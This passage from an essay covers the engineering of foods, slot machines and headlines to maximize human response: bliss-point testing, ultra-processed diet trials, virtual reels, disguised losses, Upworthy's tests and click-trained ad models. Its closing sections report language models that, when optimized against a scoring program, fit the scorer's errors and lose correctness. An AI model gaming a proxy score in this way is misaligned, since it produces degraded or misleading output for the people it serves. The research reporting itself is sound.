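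That game does resemble one way of misleading people with arguments, though. The players reasonably went back to a square that had paid out more often when they tried it. They went wrong because the adversary controlled which evidence they saw, and a careful reader who sees only selected facts is in a similar position. Unlike the players, however, the reader can usually look for evidence elsewhere.

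In a closer test, people would read claims with real content and could check them and change their minds, and researchers would score the search on people's final conclusions. Training a system to persuade is closer to this than any experiment on neurons or squares.

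## Engineered foods

For decades, food companies have developed products by making many versions, giving them to tasters and keeping the one the tasters like best. Researchers can measure the effect on eating fairly easily by weighing what people leave on their plates.

### The bliss point

Howard Moskowitz, an American food-industry consultant, is the best-known practitioner of this search. He calls its target the bliss point, the level of an ingredient at which people like a food most. Moss (2013), in *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*, which the website Grandmother Africa reposted, quotes his account of developing Prego pasta sauce for Campbell. As a product gets sweeter, people like it more at first, but their liking peaks at a middle level. The simplest curve with this shape is

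rating = a + b·x − c·x²

where x is the amount of sugar and the developer estimates a, b and c from tasters' ratings. The peak is at x = b/(2c). If a is 2, b is 1.2 and c is 0.1, the best amount is 6 and its rating is 5.6. The curve is nearly flat there, so reducing the sugar to 5 lowers the rating only to 5.5.

The method also works for sugar, salt and fat together, but the formula needs extra terms because the best amount of sugar may depend on the amount of salt. With three ingredients, the formula has ten numbers to estimate, so a few dozen test recipes can be enough to predict the best one, even if nobody has tasted it yet. Moss reported in *10 food secrets you need to know* that Moskowitz tested 61 versions of a new Dr Pepper flavour in 3,904 tastings (64 per version) and used regression, the standard technique for fitting such formulas.

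Moskowitz also found that tasters fall into groups with different bliss points. In Retro Report's *Bliss Point*, he recalls that this led first to three or four kinds of Prego and eventually to 37. Suppose half of customers prefer a sweetness of 4 and half prefer 8. On the curve above, a single sauce at 6 would score 0.4 points lower with each group than a sauce made to that group's taste. Tailoring a product can therefore increase its appeal without making it more extreme.

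### Fat and carbohydrate together

Some pairs of ingredients are more rewarding together than alone. In 2018, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues found that people would pay more for snacks containing both fat and carbohydrate than for snacks with mainly one of them, even though they liked the snacks equally and the calories were the same. Brain areas involved in reward also responded more strongly to the combination. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, a mixture of fat and carbohydrate made rats eat as much as a snack food did, but neither did so alone.

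Few unprocessed foods are rich in both fat and carbohydrate, so the mixture may be a supernormal stimulus like the red rod, which combined several features that excite a chick. But Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the extra reward in people of healthy weight but not in people with overweight or obesity. This is some evidence against the idea that the mixture's appeal explains obesity, although years of eating such foods might have dulled the response in the heavier participants.

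### Eating more without liking it more

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) directly measured how much people eat, which ratings and prices don't show. Ten men and ten women lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks and were offered two diets for two weeks each, in random order. In one diet, more than 80% of the calories came from ultra-processed foods, which are industrial formulations made mostly of cheap refined ingredients and additives. The other diet had no ultra-processed foods.

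Each day the researchers offered meals and snacks containing about 5,400 kcal, roughly twice what participants needed, and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. They closely matched the meals on the two diets for calories, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fibre. Participants ate 508 kcal (about a fifth) more a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, not protein. In the second week of each diet, the difference was still 459 kcal a day.

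Participants didn't rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. The average difference was 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.1, so the data fit anything from no difference to about 11 points. Participants rated the meals after the first bite, so the ratings may not reflect how much they enjoyed the rest. Even so, the trial provides no clear evidence that people ate more because they liked the food more. The learned distrust that Nguyen hopes for depends on people noticing the appeal, and these participants would have had little warning.

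The excess nearly disappeared on the one day a week that each participant spent in a sealed chamber that measured energy use. On those days, participants ate meals reserved for the chamber and consumed 2,651 kcal on one diet and 2,627 kcal on the other. The effect evidently depends on the particular meals or the setting, not just on whether the food is ultra-processed.

### Calories per gram, chewing or taste

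The two diets had the same calories per gram overall, but only because Hall's team dissolved fibre supplements in drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram. Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods* (2025), that manufacturers remove water from these foods to extend their shelf life, which also concentrates the calories.

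In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues reanalysed the trial and found that the unprocessed meals participants put together were 57% heavier than the ultra-processed ones, as HealthDay reported in *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026). Participants therefore partly adjusted to the denser ultra-processed food by eating about 36% less of it by weight, but they would have had to eat 46% less to cancel out an 85% rise in calories per gram. By this rough calculation, they would have eaten 18% more calories on the ultra-processed diet, which is close to what the trial found.

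People can't sense calories directly, so they probably rely on cues such as the bulk of a meal. Calorie-dense food makes bulk a less reliable cue. If Hall is right about shelf life, nobody had to search for this exploit, just as nobody designed the beer bottle to attract beetles. Sales may have favoured it later, since people can eat more of a snack that fills them up slowly.

Hall designed a follow-up study to separate the effects of calories per gram from those of hyper-palatability. Researchers class a food as hyper-palatable if it exceeds set thresholds for fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. Participants ate each of four diets for a week. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) gives the composition of the diets, excluding snacks.

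| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, dense and more hyper-palatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |
| Ultra-processed, dense and less hyper-palatable | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, less dense and less hyper-palatable | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |

In an interim analysis of 18 of the planned 36 participants, the largest difference in intake was about 1,000 kcal a day. In the finished study, which Hall described in IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, people still overate on the energy-dense, more hyper-palatable diet compared with the minimally processed one. Lowering both properties prevented this, even though about 80% of the calories still came from ultra-processed food.

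Foods are classed as "hyper-palatable" by thresholds for what they contain. The name is misleading, as Hall admits, because people didn't report enjoying those meals more. More than half of the calories in the minimally processed diet also came from foods that meet the definition.

Other researchers emphasize eating speed. People ate faster on the ultra-processed diet in Hall's first trial, perhaps because soft food needs less chewing, and so may have eaten too much before they felt full. In a Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues, people ate 813 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, which the researchers attributed to less chewing, according to the nutrition scholar Nestle (2024).

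Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of this explanation in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 adults two diets for two weeks each. Both were about 95% ultra-processed and had the same calories per gram, but one consisted of foods whose texture slows eating. Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slower diet and liked its meals about as much as those on the other diet. The slower diet also had less fat and more protein, but the researchers' analysis suggested that this didn't explain the difference in intake. Body weight didn't differ between the diets.

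In Hall's follow-up, by contrast, people ate at the same speed on every diet, yet their intake varied by hundreds of kilocalories. The two results are compatible, because

calories per minute = grams per minute × calories per gram

and raising either number gets more energy into the stomach before fullness sets in. Forde changed the first number and Hall changed the second. Neither result shows that taste is irrelevant, since both teams kept it roughly equal.

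Taste may matter more when people eat at home. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the UPDATE trial, which delivered food to 55 adults in England for eight weeks on each of two diets. Both diets followed official healthy-eating advice. Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. But they rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, and ten of them withdrew while on it, compared with none on the ultra-processed diet. Some of the extra weight loss may have come from less enjoyable food, although the ultra-processed diet was also denser.

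In *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026), David Ludwig, a Harvard endocrinologist, disputes the focus on taste and proposes looking at how foods affect metabolism instead. A newer trial, described in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026), offers him some support. An ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients. But a rise in insulin after one meal doesn't show that people will eat more later. The evidence that calories per gram and eating speed affect intake is stronger, because researchers changed those properties and measured what people ate.

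### Whether "addiction" is the right word

When Retro Report asked Moskowitz whether the bliss point makes people addicted to food, he replied, "Absolutely not. It just makes it delicious." *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy* (2026), by contrast, compares food companies with tobacco companies, arguing that both optimize products for repeated use while stressing personal responsibility. Gearhardt, a coauthor, discloses that she has advised law firms on ultra-processed food.

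Hall's first trial suggests that the ultra-processed diet moderately increased how much most participants ate, rather than making a few lose control while the rest ate normally. The average increase was 508 kcal, and its standard error of 106 kcal implies a standard deviation of about 470 kcal across participants. If the individual differences followed a bell curve, roughly six participants in seven ate more on the ultra-processed diet. But the researchers excluded anyone with an eating disorder, so the trial can't show how such foods affect the people most likely to lose control.

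In the UPDATE trial, participants also found it easier to resist the food they craved most after eight weeks on the minimally processed diet, more so than on the ultra-processed diet. A believer in food addiction could call this recovery, while a sceptic could say that addicts don't usually recover so easily. "Addiction" may well describe some people's eating, but the feeding trials don't justify using it for the average person's extra 500 kcal.

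Tobacco companies owned many famous food brands. Philip Morris had Kool-Aid and Kraft, and R. J. Reynolds had Hawaiian Punch, as *Binge Eating Disorder Is a Social Justice Issue* notes. Fazzino and colleagues (2023) compared foods sold by tobacco-owned brands between 1988 and 2001 with similar foods from other companies. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to be hyper-palatable because of their fat and salt, and 80% more likely because of their carbohydrate and salt. By 2018, hyper-palatable foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had ever owned the brand.

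This fits Yudkowsky's argument that competitors have to match each other's temptations. It is weaker evidence that cigarette makers knew how to make food addictive, because they may have bought or promoted brands that already sold well. The measure also counts nutrients, and Hall's results show that these can be only loosely related to pleasure.

### Reformulation, labels and lawsuits

The trials by Hall and Forde show that manufacturers could reduce overeating without giving up ultra-processed food. The ingredients for Forde's slow diet cost €37 a day, compared with €36 for the fast one. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* compared foods from 17 countries and found that those from Italy and Germany were much less likely to be hyper-palatable than American ones, so industrial production evidently doesn't make every country's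 food the same. But adding water may shorten a product's shelf life, and making a snack more filling may reduce its sales.

In 2016 Chile began requiring black warning labels on packaged foods high in calories, sugar, salt or saturated fat, and restricted their marketing to children and their sale in schools. Taillie and colleagues (2021) estimated that calories bought from the labelled products fell by about 24% compared with the earlier trend, but that total calories bought fell by only 3.5%, partly because people bought more of other products. Because the labels were introduced along with the other restrictions, the effect of the labels alone is hard to isolate.

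A 2025 series of papers in the *Lancet* called for much broader action against ultra-processed food. Its review of 104 long-term studies found that 92 linked the food to a higher risk of at least one chronic disease. *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy* (2026) points out that people who eat a lot of it may also smoke more, exercise less and earn less, and that statistical adjustments may not fully remove the effects of these differences. The feeding trials avoid this problem, but they last only weeks, so they can't show who develops a disease decades later.

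Lawsuits have achieved little so far. Bryce Martinez, who had developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease by age 16, sued Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola, Nestlé and eight other companies, accusing them of deliberately engineering addictive products (Ong, 2026, *What Big Food really doesn't want you to know about ultra-processed snacks*). A federal judge dismissed his complaint in August 2025 because it didn't tie his illness closely enough to particular products. That December, San Francisco's city attorney sued several companies, alleging that they intended to hack "human biological instincts" with hyper-palatable food, and asked the court to bar deceptive marketing, among other remedies. The feeding trials suggest that people can overeat without noticing anything unusual about the taste, which would make the city's case harder to argue than if hyper-palatable food simply tasted better.

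## Slot machines

Food researchers had to run trials to learn which properties of a meal make people eat more, but much of the equivalent information about slot machines is already written down. Manufacturers draw up a PAR sheet for each game, a design document that lists the symbols on each reel, the prizes and the odds. In *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon (2009) analysed 23 of these sheets for four games, which they obtained under Ontario's freedom-of-information law.

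The sheets make it possible to compare what players see with what they are likely to get. The closest thing a slot machine has to merit is its payback percentage, the share of the money staked that it returns in the long run. People also pay for the fun of playing, which the sheets don't list. Players can't see the payback percentage, so they have to judge a machine by its symbols, sounds and small wins.

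### Virtual reels

A traditional machine has three physical reels, usually with 22 stops each. Some stops show a symbol and the rest are blank. If every stop were equally likely, a jackpot that needs one particular stop on each reel would come on average once in 22³ = 10,648 spins. A virtual reel is a longer list of stops that exists only in software. For each spin, the computer picks a virtual stop at random and looks up in a table which physical stop to show. The designer can therefore make any physical stop come up more or less often.

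Suppose each reel has 64 hidden stops. The jackpot symbol gets one, and the blanks on either side get five each. The jackpot now comes up once in 64³ = 262,144 spins, about 25 times less often than a player would expect from the visible reels. On each reel, the symbol lands just above or below the payline (the row on which symbols must match) ten times as often as on it. The table compares the two designs for a window that shows three rows.

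| | 22 equally likely stops | 64 hidden stops |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | 1 spin in 10,648 | 1 spin in 262,144 |
| Jackpot symbol visible on at least one reel | 36% of spins | 43% of spins |
| Jackpot symbol visible on all three reels | 1 spin in 394 | 1 spin in 197 |

The second design shows the jackpot symbol more often but pays the jackpot far less often. Harrigan and Dixon timed traditional machines at about 600 spins an hour. At that speed, a player would see all three jackpot symbols in the window about three times an hour, but would wait an average of 437 hours for the jackpot.

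None of the 23 sheets has 64 hidden stops, but Double Diamond Deluxe comes close, with 72 hidden stops mapped onto 22 visible ones on each reel. On its first reel, a jackpot symbol has one hidden stop and the blanks beside it have five each. Harrigan and Dixon say the symbol appears off the line five times as often as on it, but that ratio applies to each side separately. The jackpot is more common than this layout suggests. Eight of the 373,248 combinations pay it, or one in 46,656. Two jackpot stops on each reel would give those odds. If all 22 visible stops were equally likely, two jackpot stops per reel would pay once in 1,331 plays.

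A reel drawn on a screen can be as long as the designer likes, so video machines don't need virtual reels. In Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, which has five reels of 46 to 50 symbols, the top prize comes once in about 8.1 million plays. Its bonus round requires a lobster on each of the first three reels, which have two, five and six lobsters. Players therefore often see lobsters on the second and third reels and none on the first. Spreading the same 13 lobsters as four, four and five would trigger the bonus a third more often.

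Ontario had approved seven versions of Lobstermania that look identical but pay back between 85% and 96.2%. A player loses an average of 15 cents per dollar staked on the worst version and 3.8 cents on the best. Yet the chance of winning something on a given line is 4.9% on the worst and 5.2% on the best, so a fourfold difference in average loss barely affects how often the player wins. Luck also hides much of the difference in payback. After 1,000 plays on Double Diamond Deluxe, which has a payback of 92.6%, about nine players in ten will have got back between 59% and 126% of their stakes.

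### Losses disguised as wins

Many video slot machines let players bet on several lines at once. A player might bet 20 credits, win 5 on one line and hear winning sounds, despite being 15 credits worse off. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Harrigan and Dixon worked out how common these losses are by running through all 259 million possible outcomes of one version of Lobstermania. With a bet on a single line, 5.25% of spins pay something, and none of those payments is smaller than the bet. With bets on all 15 lines, 33.5% of spins pay something, but 61% of those pay less than the bet. Only about 13% of spins make a profit, so the machine signals a win more than twice as often as the player actually comes out ahead. (Harrigan and Dixon give the share of disguised losses as 35% in their conclusion, but their table and main text both give 61%.)

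Researchers can test whether players take these outcomes for wins by measuring bodily arousal through sweat, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. Skin conductance rises more after wins than after losses, and more after larger wins, according to *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*. In an experiment described in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, novices responded as strongly to disguised losses as to real wins, and less strongly to ordinary losses.

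The systematic review *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* found that disguised losses also lead players to overestimate how often they have won. In 200 spins of Lobstermania, a player who treated every payment as a win would count about 67 wins, but only about 26 of those spins would have made a profit.

Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, changed the sound a simulated slot machine played after disguised losses, but not the odds or prizes. When the sound was negative, players' pause before the next spin became more like their pause after an ordinary loss. Their estimates of how often they had won also fell, though only under some conditions. This is fairly direct evidence that the sound itself misleads people.

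### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win. In a game of skill it can be a useful cue, since a player who keeps coming close may be improving. On a slot machine, a random number generator decides every spin, so a near miss gives no information about the next spin.

In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues tested people on a simplified slot machine. Participants found near misses less pleasant than clear misses but wanted to play more after them, though only when they had arranged the gamble themselves. As with the ultra-processed meals in Hall's trial, a stronger pull didn't require more enjoyment. Near misses also activated some of the brain areas that responded to winning money.

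Wanting to play isn't the same as playing for longer, and the evidence that near misses prolong play is mixed. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* cites older experiments in which people gambled longer when about 30% of outcomes were near misses. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* reports new experiments that did not find this, and lists eight earlier studies that found no reliable reinforcing effect. Both papers cite work by MacLin and colleagues, the first as evidence for the effect and the second as evidence against it.

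Many of these experiments stop paying out wins and measure how long people keep playing. The newer experiments also cast doubt on that method, so their failure to find longer play isn't decisive either. Near misses might instead affect which machine people choose or how much they bet. Palmer et al. (2023) tested some of these possibilities in preregistered experiments with 148 to 172 people each. They found effects on motivation, how quickly people started the next spin and how much they bet. Near misses probably increase the urge to gamble, but the evidence that they keep people at a machine longer is weak.

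### Speed and time on the machine

A player's average loss is easy to calculate:

loss per hour = stake × spins per hour × (1 − payback)

Harrigan and Dixon timed video machines at about 1,200 spins an hour, or about 2,400 when players pressed a button to stop the reels early. At $1 a spin on the version of Lobstermania that pays back 85% of the money bet, the average loss is $180 an hour without the button and $360 with it. The button doesn't affect the result, but it may make players think they can influence where the reels stop.

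Players lose money faster on a machine with a low payback, but their sessions also end sooner. A player with $10 who bets $1 a spin will last on average about 67 spins on the 85% version and 263 on the 96.2% version. A casino that wants people to stay may therefore prefer a higher payback.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). She described an industry that aimed to increase "time on device" and used loyalty cards to track how each customer played. Designers and casinos could use this data to select games by how long people played them, much as social media algorithms later selected posts by engagement (clicks, comments and viewing time). Many of the heavy gamblers Schüll met said they played less to win than to stay absorbed in what they called "the zone". Her fieldwork is good evidence of what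 the industry was trying to do, but it can't show how much any one feature lengthened play.

### How much of the money comes from problem gamblers

Harrigan and Dixon cite a 2004 estimate that problem gamblers provided about 60% of Ontario's slot machine revenue, but only 22% of revenue from casino table games. In a Nova Scotia survey summarised by the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling, casual players made up 75% of machine players but supplied 4% of revenue, while problem gamblers made up about 4% of players and supplied 53%. On these figures, the average problem gambler lost roughly 250 times as much as the average casual player.

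New Hampshire Public Radio's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) reports that University of Massachusetts researchers found 90% of gambling revenue came from people who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. This group is much broader than problem gamblers, and casinos offer more than slot machines, so the figure doesn't show that revenue has become more concentrated since the Canadian estimates.

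In Britain, 2.4% of adults scored as problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire in 2025, down from 2.7% in 2024, according to SBC News (2026). The Gambling Commission found that 13% of people who had played slots in the previous four weeks reported severe consequences from gambling, compared with 7% of those who had placed bets. The slots players may also gamble in other ways, so slots may not have caused all their problems. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) concluded that the industry relies heavily on a small share of higher-spending customers, and recommended a complete ban on gambling advertising.

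Part of this concentration follows from the definition of problem gambling, since one of its signs is losing more than one can afford. People who are already in difficulty may also seek out slot machines. Even so, the pattern is very different from the moderate, widespread effect in Hall's trial. Slot machines seem to affect most players weakly and a few very strongly, which supports the strong reading to some extent, but only for a minority.

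### British limits on stakes and speed

Great Britain introduced a maximum stake for online slots in 2025. A limit of £5 a spin took effect for all adults on 9 April, and a lower limit of £2 for those aged 18 to 24 followed on 21 May, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*. The aim was to reduce the intensity of losses among people suffering from or at risk of gambling harm, as the Regulatory Policy Committee (2024) noted in its review of the proposal.

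A separate rule requires each spin to take at least 2.5 seconds, according to Prowess' *New Stake Limit Guidance Provides More Protection For Online Players*, so a player can make at most 1,440 spins an hour. On a game with a 95% payback, the two rules together limit the average loss to £360 an hour, or £144 for the younger group.

The stake limits didn't reduce total revenue. Official figures in PressGiochi's *Nel Q3 2025-2026, il GGY si è attestato a £1,5 miliardi* (2026) show that revenue from online slots in October to December 2025 was £788 million, up 10% from the same months of 2024, and that the number of spins rose by 7% to 25.7 billion. Tupikova's *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (2026) reports that online casino revenue, which includes slots, grew by 14.8% to £5.7 billion over the first year of the limits.

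This is less surprising given how little most people bet. The 2025 figures imply an average loss of about 3p per spin. If games pay back 95% of stakes, the average stake was about 60p, so a £5 limit would have affected few spins. Total revenue is also a poor test of the policy, since it can rise while the largest losses shrink. Sessions longer than an hour fell by 16%, but some operators had changed how they measure sessions. These totals can't show what would have happened without the limits, because there is no comparison group. The Gambling Commission planned to publish an evaluation by the end of 2026, according to *Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026).

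The effect of the speed rule is also hard to judge. The rule allows 40% fewer spins an hour than Harrigan and Dixon's players could reach with the stop button, but people can make up the difference by playing longer.

The regulator has since set rules for new gaming machines from June 2027, which Tupikova described in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*. The rules include time and loss limits and a ban on features that speed up play. The machines must also display the player's net position, which should make disguised losses easier to recognise. Existing machines are exempt, so players may keep using the older designs for years.

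## Headlines chosen by testing

Scarfe's team changed how people responded to a slot machine's losses by changing only the sound. Similarly, a new headline may lead more people to open a news story even though the story stays the same. A headline is a framing, or a way of presenting content that changes how people respond to it. The American website Upworthy, founded in 2012, tested different framings of every article it published, and researchers can now study its records.

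### How Upworthy picked a winner

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, reconstructed the process with the help of former staff. Writers looked for online material they thought deserved a bigger audience and wrote several headlines for it, sometimes with different pictures. The website showed each visitor a link to the story with one version, chosen at random, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors watched the results, stopped the test when they thought they had seen enough, and usually published the version with the highest click rate. If they didn't like the results, they could write new versions and test again.

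*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, but only about four on average reached readers. People therefore rejected most of the headlines before the test began.

Two headlines for the same story could get very different click rates. "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" got 27 clicks per 10,000 views, while "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got 120. The second headline doesn't name the superhero, so curious readers have to click to learn who it is. Readers use a headline as a cue to whether a story is worth opening, and writers can exaggerate that cue. Researchers built the training data for *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) by having a language model exaggerate chosen features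 of neutral headlines, much as Tinbergen exaggerated the features of a gull's bill.

Most gaps were smaller than the one between the superhero headlines, and some were due to chance. In the tests Robertson's team analysed, a headline got about 3,800 views on average, which at a typical click rate means about 53 clicks. If four headlines were equally good, chance alone would make the winner look about 14% better than the average of the four. Upworthy's editors must therefore often have published a headline that was no better than the ones it beat.

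### Negative words and group identity

Robertson and colleagues looked for words that consistently raised or lowered the click rate. Their data covered 22,743 tests, with about 105,000 variants and more than 370 million views. They kept the 12,448 tests in which the headline varied. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

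These changes are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%, or 139 clicks per 10,000 views. A 2.3% increase from one more negative word therefore adds about three clicks per 10,000 views, while an increase of 2.3 percentage points would add 230. The effect may still matter to a publisher with a huge audience, since 2.3% of the 8.2 million clicks in the archive is nearly 190,000.

Effects are larger when a headline also mentions a social group. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines, which had received 164 million views. The table converts both studies' results into clicks. It applies every change to the same starting rate, so the figures from Rasmussen's team are approximate.

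| Headline | Change in click rate | Clicks per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Average | | 139 |
| One more positive word | −1.0% | 138 |
| One more negative word | +2.3% | 142 |
| Negative language, no group identity | +4.3% | 145 |
| Group identity, no negative language | +5.9% | 147 |
| Negative language and group identity | +9.9% | 153 |
| Negative about the reader's own group | +1.6% | 141 |
| Negative about another group | +14.1% | 159 |

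The effects of negativity and identity roughly add up, as did those of the red rod's separate features in one of Ross-Smith's experiments. Even the strongest combination brings only about 20 more clicks per 10,000 views, and more than 98% of viewers still don't click. The direction of the effect is more worrying than its size, because a publisher who chooses headlines by clicks will learn to disparage other groups, whether or not anyone on the staff dislikes them.

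Robertson's team had predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would all raise the click rate. Sad words did, but fearful words and moral language lowered it, and angry words had no clear effect. The researchers point out that clicking is private, whereas people choose what to share partly for how it makes them look, so different emotions may drive clicking and sharing.

Matias (2024) reported that in 22% of the archive's tests, the website probably didn't properly randomize which version each visitor saw. The likely cause was a cache, a temporary store of web pages, which seems to have served everyone one version for a while before switching to the next. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

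### What a click leaves out

Every headline in a test led to the same article, so the winner can't have won because its article was better. Headlines can still differ in merit, because some describe the article more accurately than others, and a clear description may attract more of the people who would enjoy it. The archive doesn't record whether a headline was accurate or whether readers were glad they had clicked, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a winning headline described the article well or just teased it.

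A click doesn't show that someone believes a headline, either. People may open a story because the headline sounds false, or agree with it and scroll past. Robertson and colleagues also warn that their results don't show how readers felt. Measuring persuasion would require asking people what they thought before and after reading, which Upworthy had no reason to do. The tests were also limited to visitors to one website between January 2013 and April 2015, many of whom had followed links on social media.

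Some evidence suggests that people clicked on headlines they didn't want to see. Facebook acknowledged in *News Feed FYI* (2014) that posts which withhold information to attract clicks tend to get many. But when the company surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Similarly, people disliked the near misses on Clark's slot machine, but the near misses made them want to keep playing.

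### The reaction against clickbait

Upworthy's success didn't last. By the end of 2013 it had been called the fastest-growing media company in the world, and other publishers were copying its style. In March 2015 its co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year".

Facebook, which had sent Upworthy much of its audience, changed how it ranked posts. One change reduced the reach of stories that people clicked on and then quickly left. Whether readers stay is a better measure of merit than the click alone because it reflects what they did after seeing the article. The change helped, but in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016), Facebook admitted that publishers were still relying on clickbait and announced a second change.

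Readers may have tired of the style too. Robertson and colleagues found that headlines got fewer clicks as the site aged. The odds of a click fell by about 27% with each standard deviation of time in the site's history, whereas a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of negative words raised them by only 1.5%. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new. That would support Nguyen's hope that people can learn to distrust an appealing cue, but the site's layout and audience also changed over those years, and either change could have reduced clicks. The evidence that readers turned against clickbait is therefore much weaker than the evidence that platforms did.

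### Predicting clicks without readers

Upworthy needed thousands of visitors to test each headline. A model trained on old tests can estimate how a new headline will perform before any visitor sees it, which allows a search through far more headlines. Bashivan's artificial network similarly allowed a search for images without testing each one on a monkey.

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, a preprint from the company Sigmine, Jung and An (2026) tested how well language models could pick the winning headlines from Upworthy's tests. They showed a small model pairs of headlines with a clear winner and asked which one it would click on. It chose the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on click records from earlier tests, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, a much more capable model that hadn't been trained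 on the clicks, was right 72.1% of the time.

The untrained small model favoured headlines phrased as questions, though question headlines lowered clicks. Jung and An think the model's choices reflect what people say they like. If so, click records contain information about people's responses that a model can't easily get from what people write about themselves. The trained model is still far from a perfect substitute for an audience. It picked the best headline in a test only 46% of the time, from an average of about four.

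### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has used click records to train a model that writes advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method:

1. They collected old ads for which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture and target audience.
2. They trained a scoring program to predict which text in each pair had got the higher click rate.
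3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust a language model, called AdLlama, towards texts that the program scored highly. Penalties kept the texts short and stopped the model from drifting too far from its original style.

A ten-week trial in early 2024 then gave half of 34,849 American advertisers suggestions from AdLlama, and the other half suggestions from a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Those with AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%.

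The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. Facebook's system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more to choose from. Jiang's team, all current or former Meta employees, used clicks because purchases are rarer and harder to measure.

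*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at Meta that combines a scoring program with a live test. A language model rewrites human advertising texts, a program trained on past tests ranks the results, and the model then tries to improve on the top-ranked text. In the main experiment, the researchers sent 40 AI-refined versions and 10 human versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. In two smaller experiments, the advantages were 46.7% and 36.2%.

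These gains are much larger than AdLlama's, but they come from comparing the best of many AI versions with the best of a few human ones. The six most successful emails were all AI-refined, but AI versions made up four-fifths of the emails, so this would have happened about 24% of the time even if they were no better than the human ones. Of the top 15, 13 were AI-refined, compared with the 12 expected by chance. Much of the advantage may therefore come from trying more versions, which AI makes possible by producing them cheaply.

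The scoring program predicted the performance of individual emails poorly. The email it scored highest finished 43rd out of 50, and it ranked the actual winner 19th. Lee and colleagues also had the language model revise texts repeatedly to raise their scores, then rated the results with a second program trained on separate data. One round of revision raised the second program's average score by 0.36, but after three rounds the gain had shrunk to 0.16. The later rounds lowered this independent score because they were fitting the first program's mistakes.

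### What training on the score does to the text

Optimizing ads for response can reduce their quality. In *RELATE*, a study from the Chinese search company Baidu, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search ads with different rewards. When they added a reward for predicted conversions (views that lead to a click and then to an action the advertiser wants), the predicted rate rose from 0.13% to 0.45%. But the score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and the ads became much more repetitive.

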